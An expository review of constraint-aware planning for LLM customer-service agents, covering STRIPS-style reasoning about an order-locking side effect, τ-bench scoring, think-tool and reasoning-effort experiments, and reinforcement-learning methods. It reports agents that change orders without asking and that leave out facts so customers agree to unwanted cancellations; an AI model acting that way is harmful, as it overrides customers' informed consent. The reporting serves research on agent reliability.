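# Constraint-Aware Planning in LLM Agents: Reasoning about Rules, Prerequisites and Side Effects before Acting

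## What an agent must work out before it acts

A large language model (LLM) agent uses a language model to carry out a task by calling tools, which are functions that look something up or change something, and reading the results. Companies have begun to use these agents for customer service tasks such as booking flights, cancelling orders and changing phone plans. The rules for this work require the agent to do some steps before others and refuse some requests, and the agent cannot undo every call it makes. Constraint-aware planning aims to have the agent work through these constraints before it makes a call, when it can still correct a mistake before it has any effect.

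### The loop and the plan

Most agents run on the same simple loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes an agent that reasons about its task, calls a tool, observes the result and updates its state, repeating these steps until the task is complete or the program hits a limit. This pattern is often called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. At each step the agent has to choose only the next call, and nothing in the loop requires it to think further ahead. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes an agent repairing an authentication bug. It searches the files, reads them, writes a fix, runs the tests and then switches to a different fix. By then it has dropped its original plan without leaving a record of the change.

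Alternatively, an agent can plan the whole sequence before carrying it out. It can then find a conflict between the second step and the fifth before the first one runs. But such a plan is brittle, because a tool call may fail or an early result may make the later steps pointless. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) therefore recommends another model call after each step to review the original plan and either continue it, replace it or declare the task done. Many systems combine the two approaches by having a planner write a plan and hand it to an ordinary loop. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that nothing in the program then makes the agent follow the plan.

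### One order, two changes

Suppose a customer has ordered a blue shirt that has not yet shipped. She now wants a red one, sent to a new address. The agent has a tool for each change. The rules come from the retail policy of τ-bench, a benchmark built on simulated customer-service conversations. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prints the revised wording used here in full.

The first relevant passage covers every change to an order before delivery: "An order can only be modified if its status is 'pending'". The second, further down in the part on changing items, allows the agent to change items only once. Doing so moves the order to a new status, "pending (items modified)". After that, "The agent will not be able to modify or cancel the order anymore."

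So the address has to come first. The policy doesn't state that order. The part on items includes an instruction to remind the customer to name every item she wants to change, but it doesn't mention addresses. The agent has to infer the order itself by combining the two passages.

The example contains all three things an agent has to reason about. A *policy constraint* is a written rule on what the agent may do, must do or must refuse. Under this policy, a shirt may be changed to another shirt but never to a shoe, so the agent should refuse if the customer asks for the shoe. A *prerequisite* is a condition that must hold, or a step that must come first, before an action is possible or allowed. Before changing the address, the agent must have located the customer's account, looked up the order, found it pending, listed the details of the change and obtained an explicit yes. A *side effect*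 is a change beyond the call's intended result. When the customer asks for a red shirt, making that change also locks her order, which she did not request.

The lock is easy to miss because the item change breaks no rule by itself. The order is pending, the customer has agreed, and the new item is the same kind of product. A check on that call alone would find no problem, because the damage appears only at the next call.

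### The same example in planning terms

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions with known effects, has a compact notation for this kind of trap. In the STRIPS formalism, as *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) sets it out, a state *s* is the set of facts that are true, and every fact outside the set counts as false. An action *a* consists of three sets: its preconditions pre(*a*), its add effects add(*a*), which become true, and its delete effects del(*a*), which become false. The action is applicable in *s* only if *s* contains all of pre(*a*). The next state is then

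s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The new state is the old state with the action's deletes removed and its adds put in. A planning task consists of a start state and a goal, both of which are sets of facts. A plan is a sequence of applicable actions that leads from the start state to a state that contains every goal fact.

Planners usually store actions as templates with arguments, which *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) calls action schemas. Filling in the arguments with particular objects gives a concrete action. Similarly, a tool is a template, and a call that names a particular order and address is a concrete action.

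For the shirt order, the two actions look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change address | pending, old address | new address | old address |
| Change item | pending, old item | new item, items modified | pending, old item |

A full version would also list the customer's identity and her consent as preconditions of both actions, but here we assume these two preconditions hold throughout. The start state is {pending, old address, old item} and the goal is {new address, new item}.

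If the agent changes the address first, both preconditions of that action are in the start state, so it is applicable and results in {pending, new address, old item}. The item change needs "pending" and "old item", which are both still in the state. It produces {items modified, new address, new item}, which contains the goal.

The agent could instead change the item first. That action is also applicable, and it produces {items modified, old address, new item}. The address change requires "pending", which no longer holds, so the sequence stops with half of the goal met. No action under the policy restores "pending", and the agent cannot cancel the order and start again, because cancelling also requires a pending order. The agent could still change the default address in the customer's profile, but that is a separate record, and changing it does not redirect this parcel.

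The "only once" rule needs no separate encoding, because the item change deletes its own precondition and so cannot run twice. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) also allows negative preconditions, which are facts that must be absent. The lock could therefore be written by requiring that "items modified" be absent before the address change, with the same outcome.

The notation helps when the customer requests a third change, such as a different payment method. Under the policy, a payment change also requires a pending order but leaves it pending. The three changes can be made in six sequences, and only the two that end with the item change work. A planner can work this out from the sets, because an action that deletes a fact must come after every action that needs the fact, unless something later restores it.

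### Why this is harder for an agent

A classical planner is given those sets, but an agent gets a policy document and must use judgement to turn it into preconditions and effects. For example, the status "pending (items modified)" contains the word "pending", and only the next sentence of the policy makes clear that it doesn't count as pending. The general rule that "Exchange or modify order tools can only be called once per order" is harder to interpret. On the strictest reading, the address change would use up the one permitted call, and the customer could never have both of her requests met. The table above uses a looser reading, in which the limit applies to each tool separately. This fits the rest of the policy better, but it is still a choice between interpretations. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating compliance tests, makes such choices explicit by writing the retail tools with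 formal conditions, including a pending status and confirmation from the customer.

The agent also is not given the start state. In STRIPS, a fact absent from the state is false, but at the start of an agent's conversation it is usually just unknown. The agent cannot tell whether the shirt order is pending until a lookup returns the status. A read-only call does not change the database, but its result can determine which plans are still possible. In one of *MANTRA*'s retail tests, for example, a customer asks for a new shipping address and says she already confirms the change. To pass, the agent must look up the order and then *not* call the address tool, though nothing in her message indicates this.

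Customers also reveal their goals in pieces. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer and is told to disclose information progressively and wait for the agent's questions. Some of its scripts include requests that depend on the agent's answers. One customer, Ivan Hernandez, starts by asking when his order will arrive, so the agent can't yet plan for the requests that may follow. If the order has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If that is impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order and have the refund go to a gift card. If the refund cannot go to a gift card, he wants to cancel nothing.

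The shirt order can fail in the same way. If the customer mentions her new address only after the item change has locked the order, the agent has followed every rule and still failed her. The agent can prevent this by asking whether she wants to change anything else before it makes the item change, so it has to work out what to ask as well as what to do.

### τ-bench, τ²-bench and pass^k

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024 with two domains, retail and airline. In each task the agent receives a written policy and a set of tools that act on a database, and it talks to a simulated customer who follows a script. At the end a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one and, for some tasks, also checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. The retail domain has 500 users and 1,000 orders, and the agent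 has six tools that read and seven that write. τ²-bench, which Sierra announced in June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the customer also has 30 tools, for actions such as turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. The agent cannot use the customer's tools and has to talk the customer through each step. Telecom tasks count as solved if the final state meets set conditions, such as the phone having service.

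Under final-state scoring, an agent that gives the customer her red shirt but leaves the old address in place fails the whole task, while an agent that never asked for her consent can still end with the right database. Final-state checks are therefore better at catching forbidden or missing changes than skipped steps. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) separates these two kinds of failure and also sorts tasks by what they demand. The agent must prevent a forbidden change in only 7 of 114 retail tasks, against 24 of 50 in airline and 43 of 114 in telecom, so an average over retail tasks carries little information about refusals. The paper also finds that procedural requirements are common in the policies of all three domains, at 67.4% in airline, about 100% in retail and 98.0% in telecom. Requirements for a fixed sequence of steps are concentrated in telecom, at 54.0%, against 4.7% in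 airline and 3.6% in retail. Such a count could well miss the shirt order, because its sequence follows from a side effect and the policy never spells it out.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had annotators check conversations, and they found customer errors in 40% of those in retail, 47% in airline and 16% in telecom. Most were harmless, but 12% of retail conversations, 13% of airline and 6% of telecom contained an error that made the task impossible to complete. Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in all three domains when it released *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

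A company that deploys an agent also cares whether it succeeds every time. For this τ-bench introduced pass^k, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. With three successes in four trials:

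- k = 1: 3/4 = 0.75
- k = 2: 3/6 = 0.50
- k = 4: 0/1 = 0

With four trials per task, pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent solved all four times. Two agents with the same pass^1 of 0.75 can have very different pass^4 scores. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 0.75, while one that solves every task in three of its four trials has a pass^4 of zero.

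Methods meant to get the shirt order right in advance differ in where their constraints come from, which may be a policy document, the tool descriptions, an expert, or trial and error. They also differ in whether the agent itself or some other model or program reasons about the constraints, and whether that happens before the first call or before each one. Any gain has to be judged against its baseline, because it is much easier to improve on a bare loop than on the same model with more time to think.

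## Asking a customer-service agent to think before each call

The easiest way to get the shirt order right is to have the agent write out its reasoning before it acts. The developer doesn't have to translate the policy into preconditions and effects or use a second program to check the plan. The developer just hopes that the model will notice, while reasoning, that changing the shirt will lock the order.

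### The think tool

Anthropic's blog post *The "think" tool* (20 March 2025) describes one way to provide that room. The developer gives the agent an extra tool, alongside those that look up reservations and cancel flights. It takes a single argument, a piece of text named "thought". When the agent calls the tool, the program appends the text to the log without changing the database or showing the customer anything. Any benefit comes from the thought staying in the text that the model reads when it chooses its next call.

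Claude, Anthropic's model, already had a mode called extended thinking, in which it reasons before it begins a response. The think tool is meant for later, when a lookup has returned new information and the agent has to decide whether it now has what it needs. In the shirt order, that happens when the lookup returns the status "pending".

Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the airline domain, the plain agent had a pass^1 of 0.370, and an agent with the tool and an added prompt reached 0.570. The prompt told Claude to list the rules that applied to the request and check its planned action against them, and it included worked examples for airline cases. The tool without the prompt scored above the plain agent but well below 0.570, and extended thinking scored about the same as the tool without the prompt. In retail, where Anthropic considers the policy easier to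 follow, the tool alone raised pass^1 from 0.783 to 0.812. The gains persisted up to pass^5.

So most of the airline gain came with the prompt. None of the four arms gave Claude the prompt without the tool, so the test doesn't show whether the same instructions and examples would have worked as well in an ordinary system prompt. Anthropic tested the tool's effect separately on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, where it added 1.6% on average. The worked examples are another concern, because Anthropic wrote them for the domain it then tested on and mentions no separate set of tasks for tuning them. In December 2025, Princeton University's leaderboard for the same benchmark, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed an entire type of agent because its demonstration file contained tasks from the test.

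In its original post, Anthropic already advised against using the think tool for tasks that need only one call or have few rules, because each thought uses tokens. On 15 December 2025, it added a note at the top saying that extended thinking had improved and that it now recommended this over a separate think tool "in most cases". Docker's *Think Tool*, a documentation page for agent builders, also describes the tool as unnecessary for models with built-in reasoning.

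### A forced thought before every step

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested the think tool on five models. One version of each agent had only the ordinary tools. The other also had the think tool and had to call it before every step. The agents worked through τ-bench retail, τ-bench airline and a phone scenario from ToolSandbox, a benchmark that scores a run by how closely it matches a series of milestones. The researchers counted a phone task as passed if its score exceeded 0.9, and they ran everything three times.

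The table gives pass^1 in percent, first without the tool and then with a forced thought.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

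Requiring a thought before each call lowered scores in ten of the fifteen comparisons. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 4.4 points in retail and 2.8 in airline, and rose by 0.8 on the phone tasks. Reliability fell more, with pass^2 in retail dropping from 59.7% to 46.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 63.5% to 52.5% for GPT-4.1.

Some of these differences are due to chance, and the published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, a single run has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of this variance over tasks is exactly pass^1 minus pass^2. Each retail arm had 345 conversations, so the difference between two arms has a standard error of just under 3 points. Each airline arm had 150, which raises the standard error to about 4 points. The retail losses of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are therefore very unlikely to be chance. GPT-4.1's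 8-point gain in airline is about two standard errors, so it may well be real, but changes of a point or so are too small to distinguish from chance.

This result and Anthropic's 20-point gain can both stand because the two experiments tested different things. Anthropic let Claude decide when to think and, in the best-performing arm, showed it what a useful thought looked like. Li and colleagues forced a thought at every step and gave the models only the tool's standard description, in which the suggested use is "complex reasoning". They did not test Claude, and neither experiment included the other's best arm.

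The second experiment is evidence against the idea that a place to think is enough by itself. Li and colleagues also reworded the tool's description to tell the agent to reason about the database, the tools and its next action, which is close to asking for constraint-aware planning. Across retail and airline combined, GPT-4o then scored 52.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1 61.6%, compared with 57.8% and 64.7% without any think tool. A version that told the agent to reason about what the customer needed to know helped GPT-4o more and DeepSeek-V3.1 less, but both still scored lower than they had without the tool. Extra instructions to think briefly or at length made no reliable difference.

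An early hint of this appeared in the leaderboard published with τ-bench. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.365 when it wrote its actions as plain text and 0.325 when it also wrote a line of reasoning before each action, in the ReAct style. It scored 0.420 through its native tool-calling interface, with no reasoning step added. On pass^4, however, ReAct scored higher than plain-text actions alone, 0.160 to 0.140.

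### What the customer never heard

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to information the agent leaves out of its messages. In their main example, a customer wants to return some items and cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger pending order. The retail tools can only cancel whole orders. The agent without the think tool told her this, and she decided to keep the order. The agent with forced thoughts asked her to confirm that she wanted to cancel the hose and to give a reason. She agreed, not knowing that the rest of her order would be cancelled too.

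They call the missing element information disclosure, which means telling the customer, before she decides, whatever she needs to know and probably doesn't. This includes correcting her mistakes about the state of an order and explaining her options, the rules that limit them and the consequences of each choice. It also includes sharing useful facts the agent has looked up without being asked. In the shirt order, the agent could say, "Once I change the shirt, I can't change anything else on this order." A customer who hears that will probably mention her new address.

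In the hose example, the agent's printed thought covers the returns, the refund method and the reason for cancelling, but neither the thought nor the message mentions the whole-order rule. The rule was in the agent's instructions, yet the agent didn't bring it up even with an extra reasoning step. The example therefore doesn't quite fit the paper's title, which suggests an agent that knows the rule but doesn't share it.

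An intervention experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took 214 failed conversations with forced thoughts and paired each with a successful conversation on the same task without forced thoughts. In each failed conversation, they found the last message that asked the customer for a decision before the agent first changed the database. A model rewrote that message, and the conversation continued from there. They then measured how often a wrong first change became right and how often the agent completed the whole task correctly.

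| Added to the message | First change corrected | Task recovered |
|---|---|---|
| More words, no new facts | 6.08% | 19.00% |
| The agent's own thoughts from the failed run | 6.50% | 15.42% |
| Facts disclosed in the successful run without thinking | 11.74% | 20.25% |
| Content of the thoughts from a successful run with thinking | 16.35% | 25.55% |

Showing the customer the failing agent's thoughts improved the first change no more than padding the message with politeness. If the agent had privately worked out the decisive fact, showing its thoughts should have helped much more. Thoughts from successful runs were useful, but the experimenters had to rerun tasks, sometimes two or three times, to get them. Supplying the missing facts led to nearly twice as many corrections as padding did, so those facts do affect the next action. They hardly affected the final result, which was about one point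 better than with padding. The padded arm's 19% also gives an idea of how many failed conversations succeed simply because they get a second chance.

In the failed conversations, the agent most often neglected to correct the customer's beliefs and state rules. To address this, Li and colleagues added a short instruction to the end of the system prompt to disclose as much as possible about the current state of the database and any potential changes. For agents with forced thoughts, pass^1 over both domains rose from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In the airline domain alone, GPT-4o gained nearly 13 points.

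But the forced thoughts had lowered those agents' scores, and even with the instruction both scored slightly below the original agents, which had neither the think tool nor the instruction. Each model did best with the instruction and no forced thoughts, at 60.6% and 64.9%, though for DeepSeek-V3.1 that is an improvement of only 0.2 points. An older prompt that asks the model to assess the dialogue and plan its next move before replying did nearly as well, at 60.0% and 64.4%. Telling the customer more seems a sensible habit for these agents, with a modest effect on their scores.

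### Reasoning built into the model

Developers train newer models to reason at length before they answer or act, so these models don't need a tool to think with. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much they reason. Anthropic now recommends this extended thinking, which has produced by far the largest reported gain from thinking on these benchmarks.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it published scores on τ²-bench's telecom domain at the highest reasoning effort, "xhigh", and with reasoning switched off.

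| Model | No reasoning | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.2% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.3% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 fails about one task in ninety with reasoning and more than one in three without it. Because both results use the same model and benchmark, they are much better evidence for thinking before acting than a comparison between two different models. The gap also can't come from agents passing tasks by doing nothing, because doing nothing usually leaves the customer's phone broken.

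The comparison is still limited because OpenAI reports scores only for the lowest and highest reasoning settings, so a small amount of reasoning might already bring most of the gain. A model trained to reason may also do unusually badly when it can't, in which case a model built to act directly could score higher than 64.3%. GPT-4.1, an older model built to act directly, scored lower, but it was also weaker in general.

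More important for constraint-aware planning, we can't tell from the scores which part of the reasoning helped. A telecom agent has to work out which phone setting is causing the fault, keep track of what the customer has already tried, and follow the policy's order of steps. Reasoning could help with any of these. GPT-5.4 may check preconditions before each call, or it may just be better at diagnosing phones. To find out, an experimenter would have to hold the amount of reasoning fixed and change its subject, or do one part of the reasoning for the agent, as the workflow guidance in a later section does with the order of steps. Li and colleagues came close to the first design with their reworded think tools, but they tested models with much weaker reasoning, and neither subject gave consistently better results.

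Scores on τ²-bench Telecom have little room left to improve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% in April 2026, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer and no prompt tuning. The launch tables for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September no longer included τ²-bench.

In the airline domain, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort scored 67.7% on Princeton's cleaned version of the original test, some 30 points below its telecom result at the same setting. GPT-5.5 scored 79.5%. Princeton's 2025 leaderboard, which uses the uncleaned tasks, shows that the effect of reasoning in airline varied by model. Taking the better of two runs at each setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56% without a reasoning budget and 52% with the largest one, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 52%. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 36% at low effort to 56% at high. A single run on 50 tasks can easily be off by several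 points, so the Claude results show no visible effect, but o4-mini's gain is probably real.

*τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026), run by OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models, has the most recent scores under fixed conditions. In its table from late November 2026, GPT-5.1 leads with 80.0%, although it is a year old, and the top 39 entries all score between 75% and 80%. An earlier copy of the table, on Shopot, had Claude Fable 5 first at 79.9%. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which costs about 1.5 cents per task, scores 77.9%. Since models of such different strength score so similarly, something other than their ability to reason about rules is probably limiting their scores.

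Current retail scores are harder to find. Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on TauBench V2*, a collection of published results, lists the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B at 62.6% in retail, 66% in airline and 95% in telecom in April 2026. Sierra reported in March 2026 that, among text agents in general, reasoning models reach about 85% and non-reasoning models about 54%. That gap is close to OpenAI's, but the two groups of models may differ in much besides reasoning. In Sierra's newer banking domain, where the agent first has to find the rules, agents fail most tasks even with high reasoning effort.

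### How far the scores can be trusted

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make its scores unreliable. According to Princeton's page on the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults. Some answer keys contain wrong passenger details or values in the wrong format. Others contradict the policy, for instance by expecting the agent to cancel a flight that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The best agent scores 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the 26 tasks left after the faulty ones were removed.

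These faults matter for the think-tool experiments because both Anthropic and Li and colleagues used the original τ-bench. Better reasoning about constraints could lower the score, since an agent that checks the rules and refuses a forbidden cancellation fails a task whose answer key requires the cancellation. The faults can't explain the retail losses in Li and colleagues' table. Nobody has rerun either airline experiment on the clean tasks, so it's hard to know how much of the rise to 0.570, or of the later declines, would remain.

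The grading can misjudge an agent's work. In one task OpenRouter describes, the agent should refuse a customer who wants to cancel a basic economy booking more than 24 hours old. The checker tests only whether the database is unchanged, so an agent passes if it explains the rule, but also if it sends every customer to a human without reading the policy. GPT-4o-mini refused the cancellation in one run and carried it out in another. Elsewhere, an agent that correctly makes five changes and reports a saving of "$23,552.50" fails, because the checker looks for the characters "23553". OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host models, and chose it for its high minimum scores.

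In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) of IBM Research examine how thoroughly such tests cover the policy. For each task, a language model acting as a judge reads the policy, the customer's script and the initial database, then lists the rules that the customer's requests would break. From these lists they compute the average number of violations per task and the share of rules that at least three tasks challenge. Two more scores, from 1 to 10, measure how well a task's expected behaviour matches its description and the policy.

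To check the judges, the researchers had five models of different strength write benchmarks. The judges' scores nearly always ranked the stronger models' work higher. The scores fell when the researchers swapped expected behaviours between tasks or had airline tasks judged by the retail policy. A human annotator also rated 50 tasks. The judges agreed with the annotator best on the number of violations, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.67, and less well on some of the other scores, with correlations as low as 0.32.

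They then applied the method to the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, the corrected release. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 19 violations (0.38 per task), and the other, GPT-5.4, found 30 (0.60 per task). The best machine-written benchmarks in the study had between 1.5 and 2.3 per task. Only 31% of the policy's rules were violated in three or more tasks by the first judge's count, and 46% by the second's.

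The low consistency marks, between 3.5 and 5.3 out of 10, are much less worrying than they look. The answer key in τ³-bench usually states only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and the judge deducts points for every required step the key omits. A short but correct key therefore gets a low mark, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge.

For more than half of the airline rules, at most two tasks have a customer asking for something the rule forbids, so an agent could overlook many of these rules with little effect on its score. The coverage study did not examine telecom, and it left out retail because most tasks there lack a description of the expected behaviour. OpenAI's telecom result is less vulnerable to some of these problems than the airline scores. Leaked test tasks, for example, could raise both of GPT-5.4's scores but would not easily explain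 a gap of almost 35 points between them.

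## Training a model to plan within constraints

Using a prompt or a setting to get a model to reason more does not change the model itself. A developer who can retrain the model can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to pay more attention to constraints, so that it needs no outside solver or elaborate prompt when it plans. It addresses a common failure, in which plans meet many of the constraints but not all of them. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip requests, GPT-4o's plans satisfied 84.7% of the commonsense constraints, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and 53.6% of those the traveller stated, but only 7.8% of the plans satisfied every constraint.

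### A reward for being influenced

CARL splits each query into a goal and its constraints. In a travel request, the goal might be a week in Texas, with a budget and a ban on driving as constraints. The model writes a plan for the full query. The training program then computes the probability of that plan given the query with and without the constraints. If the model is ignoring the constraints, the two probabilities will be about equal.

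The reward for a plan *y* in answer to a query *x* is

R(x, y) = R_task(x, y) + α · KL[π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x without constraints)]

R_task is 1 if the plan passes the benchmark's own check and 0 otherwise. The second term is the constraint-aware reward. π is the probability the model assigns to the plan, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The weight α is 0.001 in the main experiments.

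Suppose a traveller refuses to drive, and the model produces two plans. The probabilities here are invented, and the bonus is the simple log ratio, one of the variants Qi and colleagues tested.

| Plan | Probability with constraint | Probability without | Task reward | Log ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies, valid | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.0011 |
| Drives, invalid | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.0014 |

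The task reward accounts for almost all of the difference between the two plans' scores. The bonus matters when every plan fails. If a third plan flies but repeats a restaurant, it gets no task reward. With the same log ratio as the valid plan, though, it still scores 0.0011, which is more than the plan that drives.

How much this matters depends on where the bonus enters the calculation. CARL mostly uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples eight answers to each query, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the bonus is part of the reward, as in the formula above, this division turns differences of a few thousandths into a full-sized training signal. But the paper's complete training objective adds the bonus after the division, so it stays small.

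For the main results, Qi and colleagues estimated the divergence with a "low-variance" estimate, whose standard form is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the probability without the constraints divided by the probability with them. This is never negative. In the example, it gives the valid plan a bonus of 0.43 and the forbidden drive a larger one of 1.61, before weighting. The bonus therefore measures how far the constraints moved the model, and only the task reward depends on whether they moved it in the right direction.

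### What the extra reward added

The fair baseline is the same reinforcement learning with only the task reward. The table gives accuracy on BlocksWorld (a puzzle about restacking blocks), the share of fully valid plans on TravelPlanner, and F1 on the planning part of T-Eval (a test of tool use).

| Model | BlocksWorld | TravelPlanner | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 31.2 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
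| Task reward only | 73.8 | 45.0 | 87.3 |
| CARL | 77.2 | 56.1 | 88.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 1.4 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| Task reward only | 42.0 | 5.6 | 86.4 |
| CARL | 52.6 | 11.7 | 87.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. On TravelPlanner, it raises Qwen3-8B's score from 2.2% to 45.0%, and the constraint-aware reward adds another 11.1 points, or 20 of the 180 test plans. That additional gain is about two standard errors, counting only chance variation in which plans pass. Results also vary between training runs. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger Qwen3 model on TravelPlanner five times under each of several rewards, and the 95% confidence intervals for its average score ranged from ±7 to ±14 points. Qi and colleagues report only one score per setting. Still, CARL beat the baseline for both models on all three benchmarks,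 so the extra reward probably helps, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The most informative ablation changes what the program removes from the query. On BlocksWorld, removing the constraints gave 77.2%, but removing the goal gave 70.4% and removing both gave 71.2%, which are both below the plain baseline's 73.8%. This is decent evidence that the contrast with the constraints matters, not just any additional signal. On T-Eval, removing only a quarter of the constraint text brought most of the gain. Sampling 16 answers per query instead of 8 raised the baseline to 75.0% but made each training step 66% slower, while CARL made it 10% slower. The weight α needs some care, because accuracy was still 75.6% at 0.005 but fell far below the baseline at 0.01.

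All three benchmarks ask the model only to write a plan. TravelPlanner has a mode in which the agent looks up flights and hotels itself, where a solver-based system scored 93.3%, but Qi and colleagues put all the travel information in the prompt. Qi and colleagues also had the models trained on BlocksWorld act step by step in two simulated environments. In a household, CARL succeeded in 21.1% of tasks and the untrained model in 21.9%. In a web shop, the figures were 1.6% and 0.8%.

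There is also little evidence that the skill carries over to new kinds of constraint. No experiment excludes one type of constraint from training and then tests the model on it. The closest test uses TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark with public transit schedules and event dates. After training on TravelPlanner, CARL met all the stated constraints in 25.7% of TripCraft plans, up from 14.8% for the untrained model, but only 1.1% of its plans were valid overall.

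Zhu and colleagues trained their models to act through tools, but the seven tools only search and calculate, so no call can interfere with a later one. Their most detailed reward gives partial credit for the share of constraints a plan satisfies, with bonuses for satisfying every constraint of one kind and for a fully valid plan. A plan in the wrong format gets no reward. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 56.9% on the 1,000 official test queries, against 21.2% for GPT-5. When they rewarded only fully valid plans, all five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model fell to zero, presumably because it almost never produced a valid plan to learn from. On τ-bench retail, which they did not train on, the larger model's score rose from 28.0% to 33.9%.

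### Reasoning in the training examples

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate example runs. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how these examples affect later tool use in *PRIOR*. They built three sets of 2,000 examples for a model that answers questions about images and can zoom in or run code. The tool-using examples had one call in the first set, two or three in the second and at least four in the third. The average reasoning before each call fell from 623 tokens in the first set to 302 in the second and 161 in the third.

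All three models then went through identical reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and they ended with similar accuracy, between 66.2% and 67.7%. But the model trained on single calls used a tool on 75% of the test questions, while the model trained on four or more calls did so on 5%.

Hu and colleagues explain this with an idealised model of the training. If *I* is the share of attempts that use a tool, *C* the success rate of those attempts and *D* the success rate of the rest, then

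dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

During reinforcement learning, a model's tool use grows only while using tools succeeds more often than working without them. Before this stage, the model trained on many tool calls scored 43.5% with tools available and 63.5% without them, so reinforcement learning would favor dropping them.

To test the role of reasoning, they kept only the 320 many-call examples with the most reasoning per call and repeated them to match the original amount of training. Over three runs, average accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.6%. In the main comparison, the filtered set scored 69.75%, against 68.39% for a random set with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths. Removing the middle of the reasoning from a larger filtered set lowered its score from 67.9% to 65.9%. The reasoning itself therefore seems to help a little, although part of the gain comes from which examples the filter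 selects.

This result is more encouraging for thinking before a tool call than Li and colleagues' result with forced thoughts, but it concerns a different kind of thinking. A typical error was code that divided by the wrong total. Neither tool came with policy rules or changed any records.

### Practice with a simulated customer

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents directly on customer-service tasks. They first had Qwen3 models imitate about 2,000 example conversations, then practise on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The only reward was 1 for completing a task correctly and 0 otherwise. The scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench.

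| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| Example conversations only | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 |

The agents had trained in two of these three domains, retail and airline. τ²-bench revises the tools and policies for both, but the large gains there still come from tests that are close to the training material. Telecom was new to the agents, and scores on it rose by 3.5 points. The two smaller models gained 2.7 and 3.5 points on it, so the effect is probably real, though it is small.

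In one of the paper's example conversations, a customer wants blue earbuds instead of white ones. The untrained agent picks a blue pair without asking and changes the order. As with the shirt order, this change locks the order. When the customer then asks for a pair without water resistance, the call fails because the order is no longer pending. After training, the agent lists blue options, asks which one the customer wants, gets an explicit yes and makes the change once.

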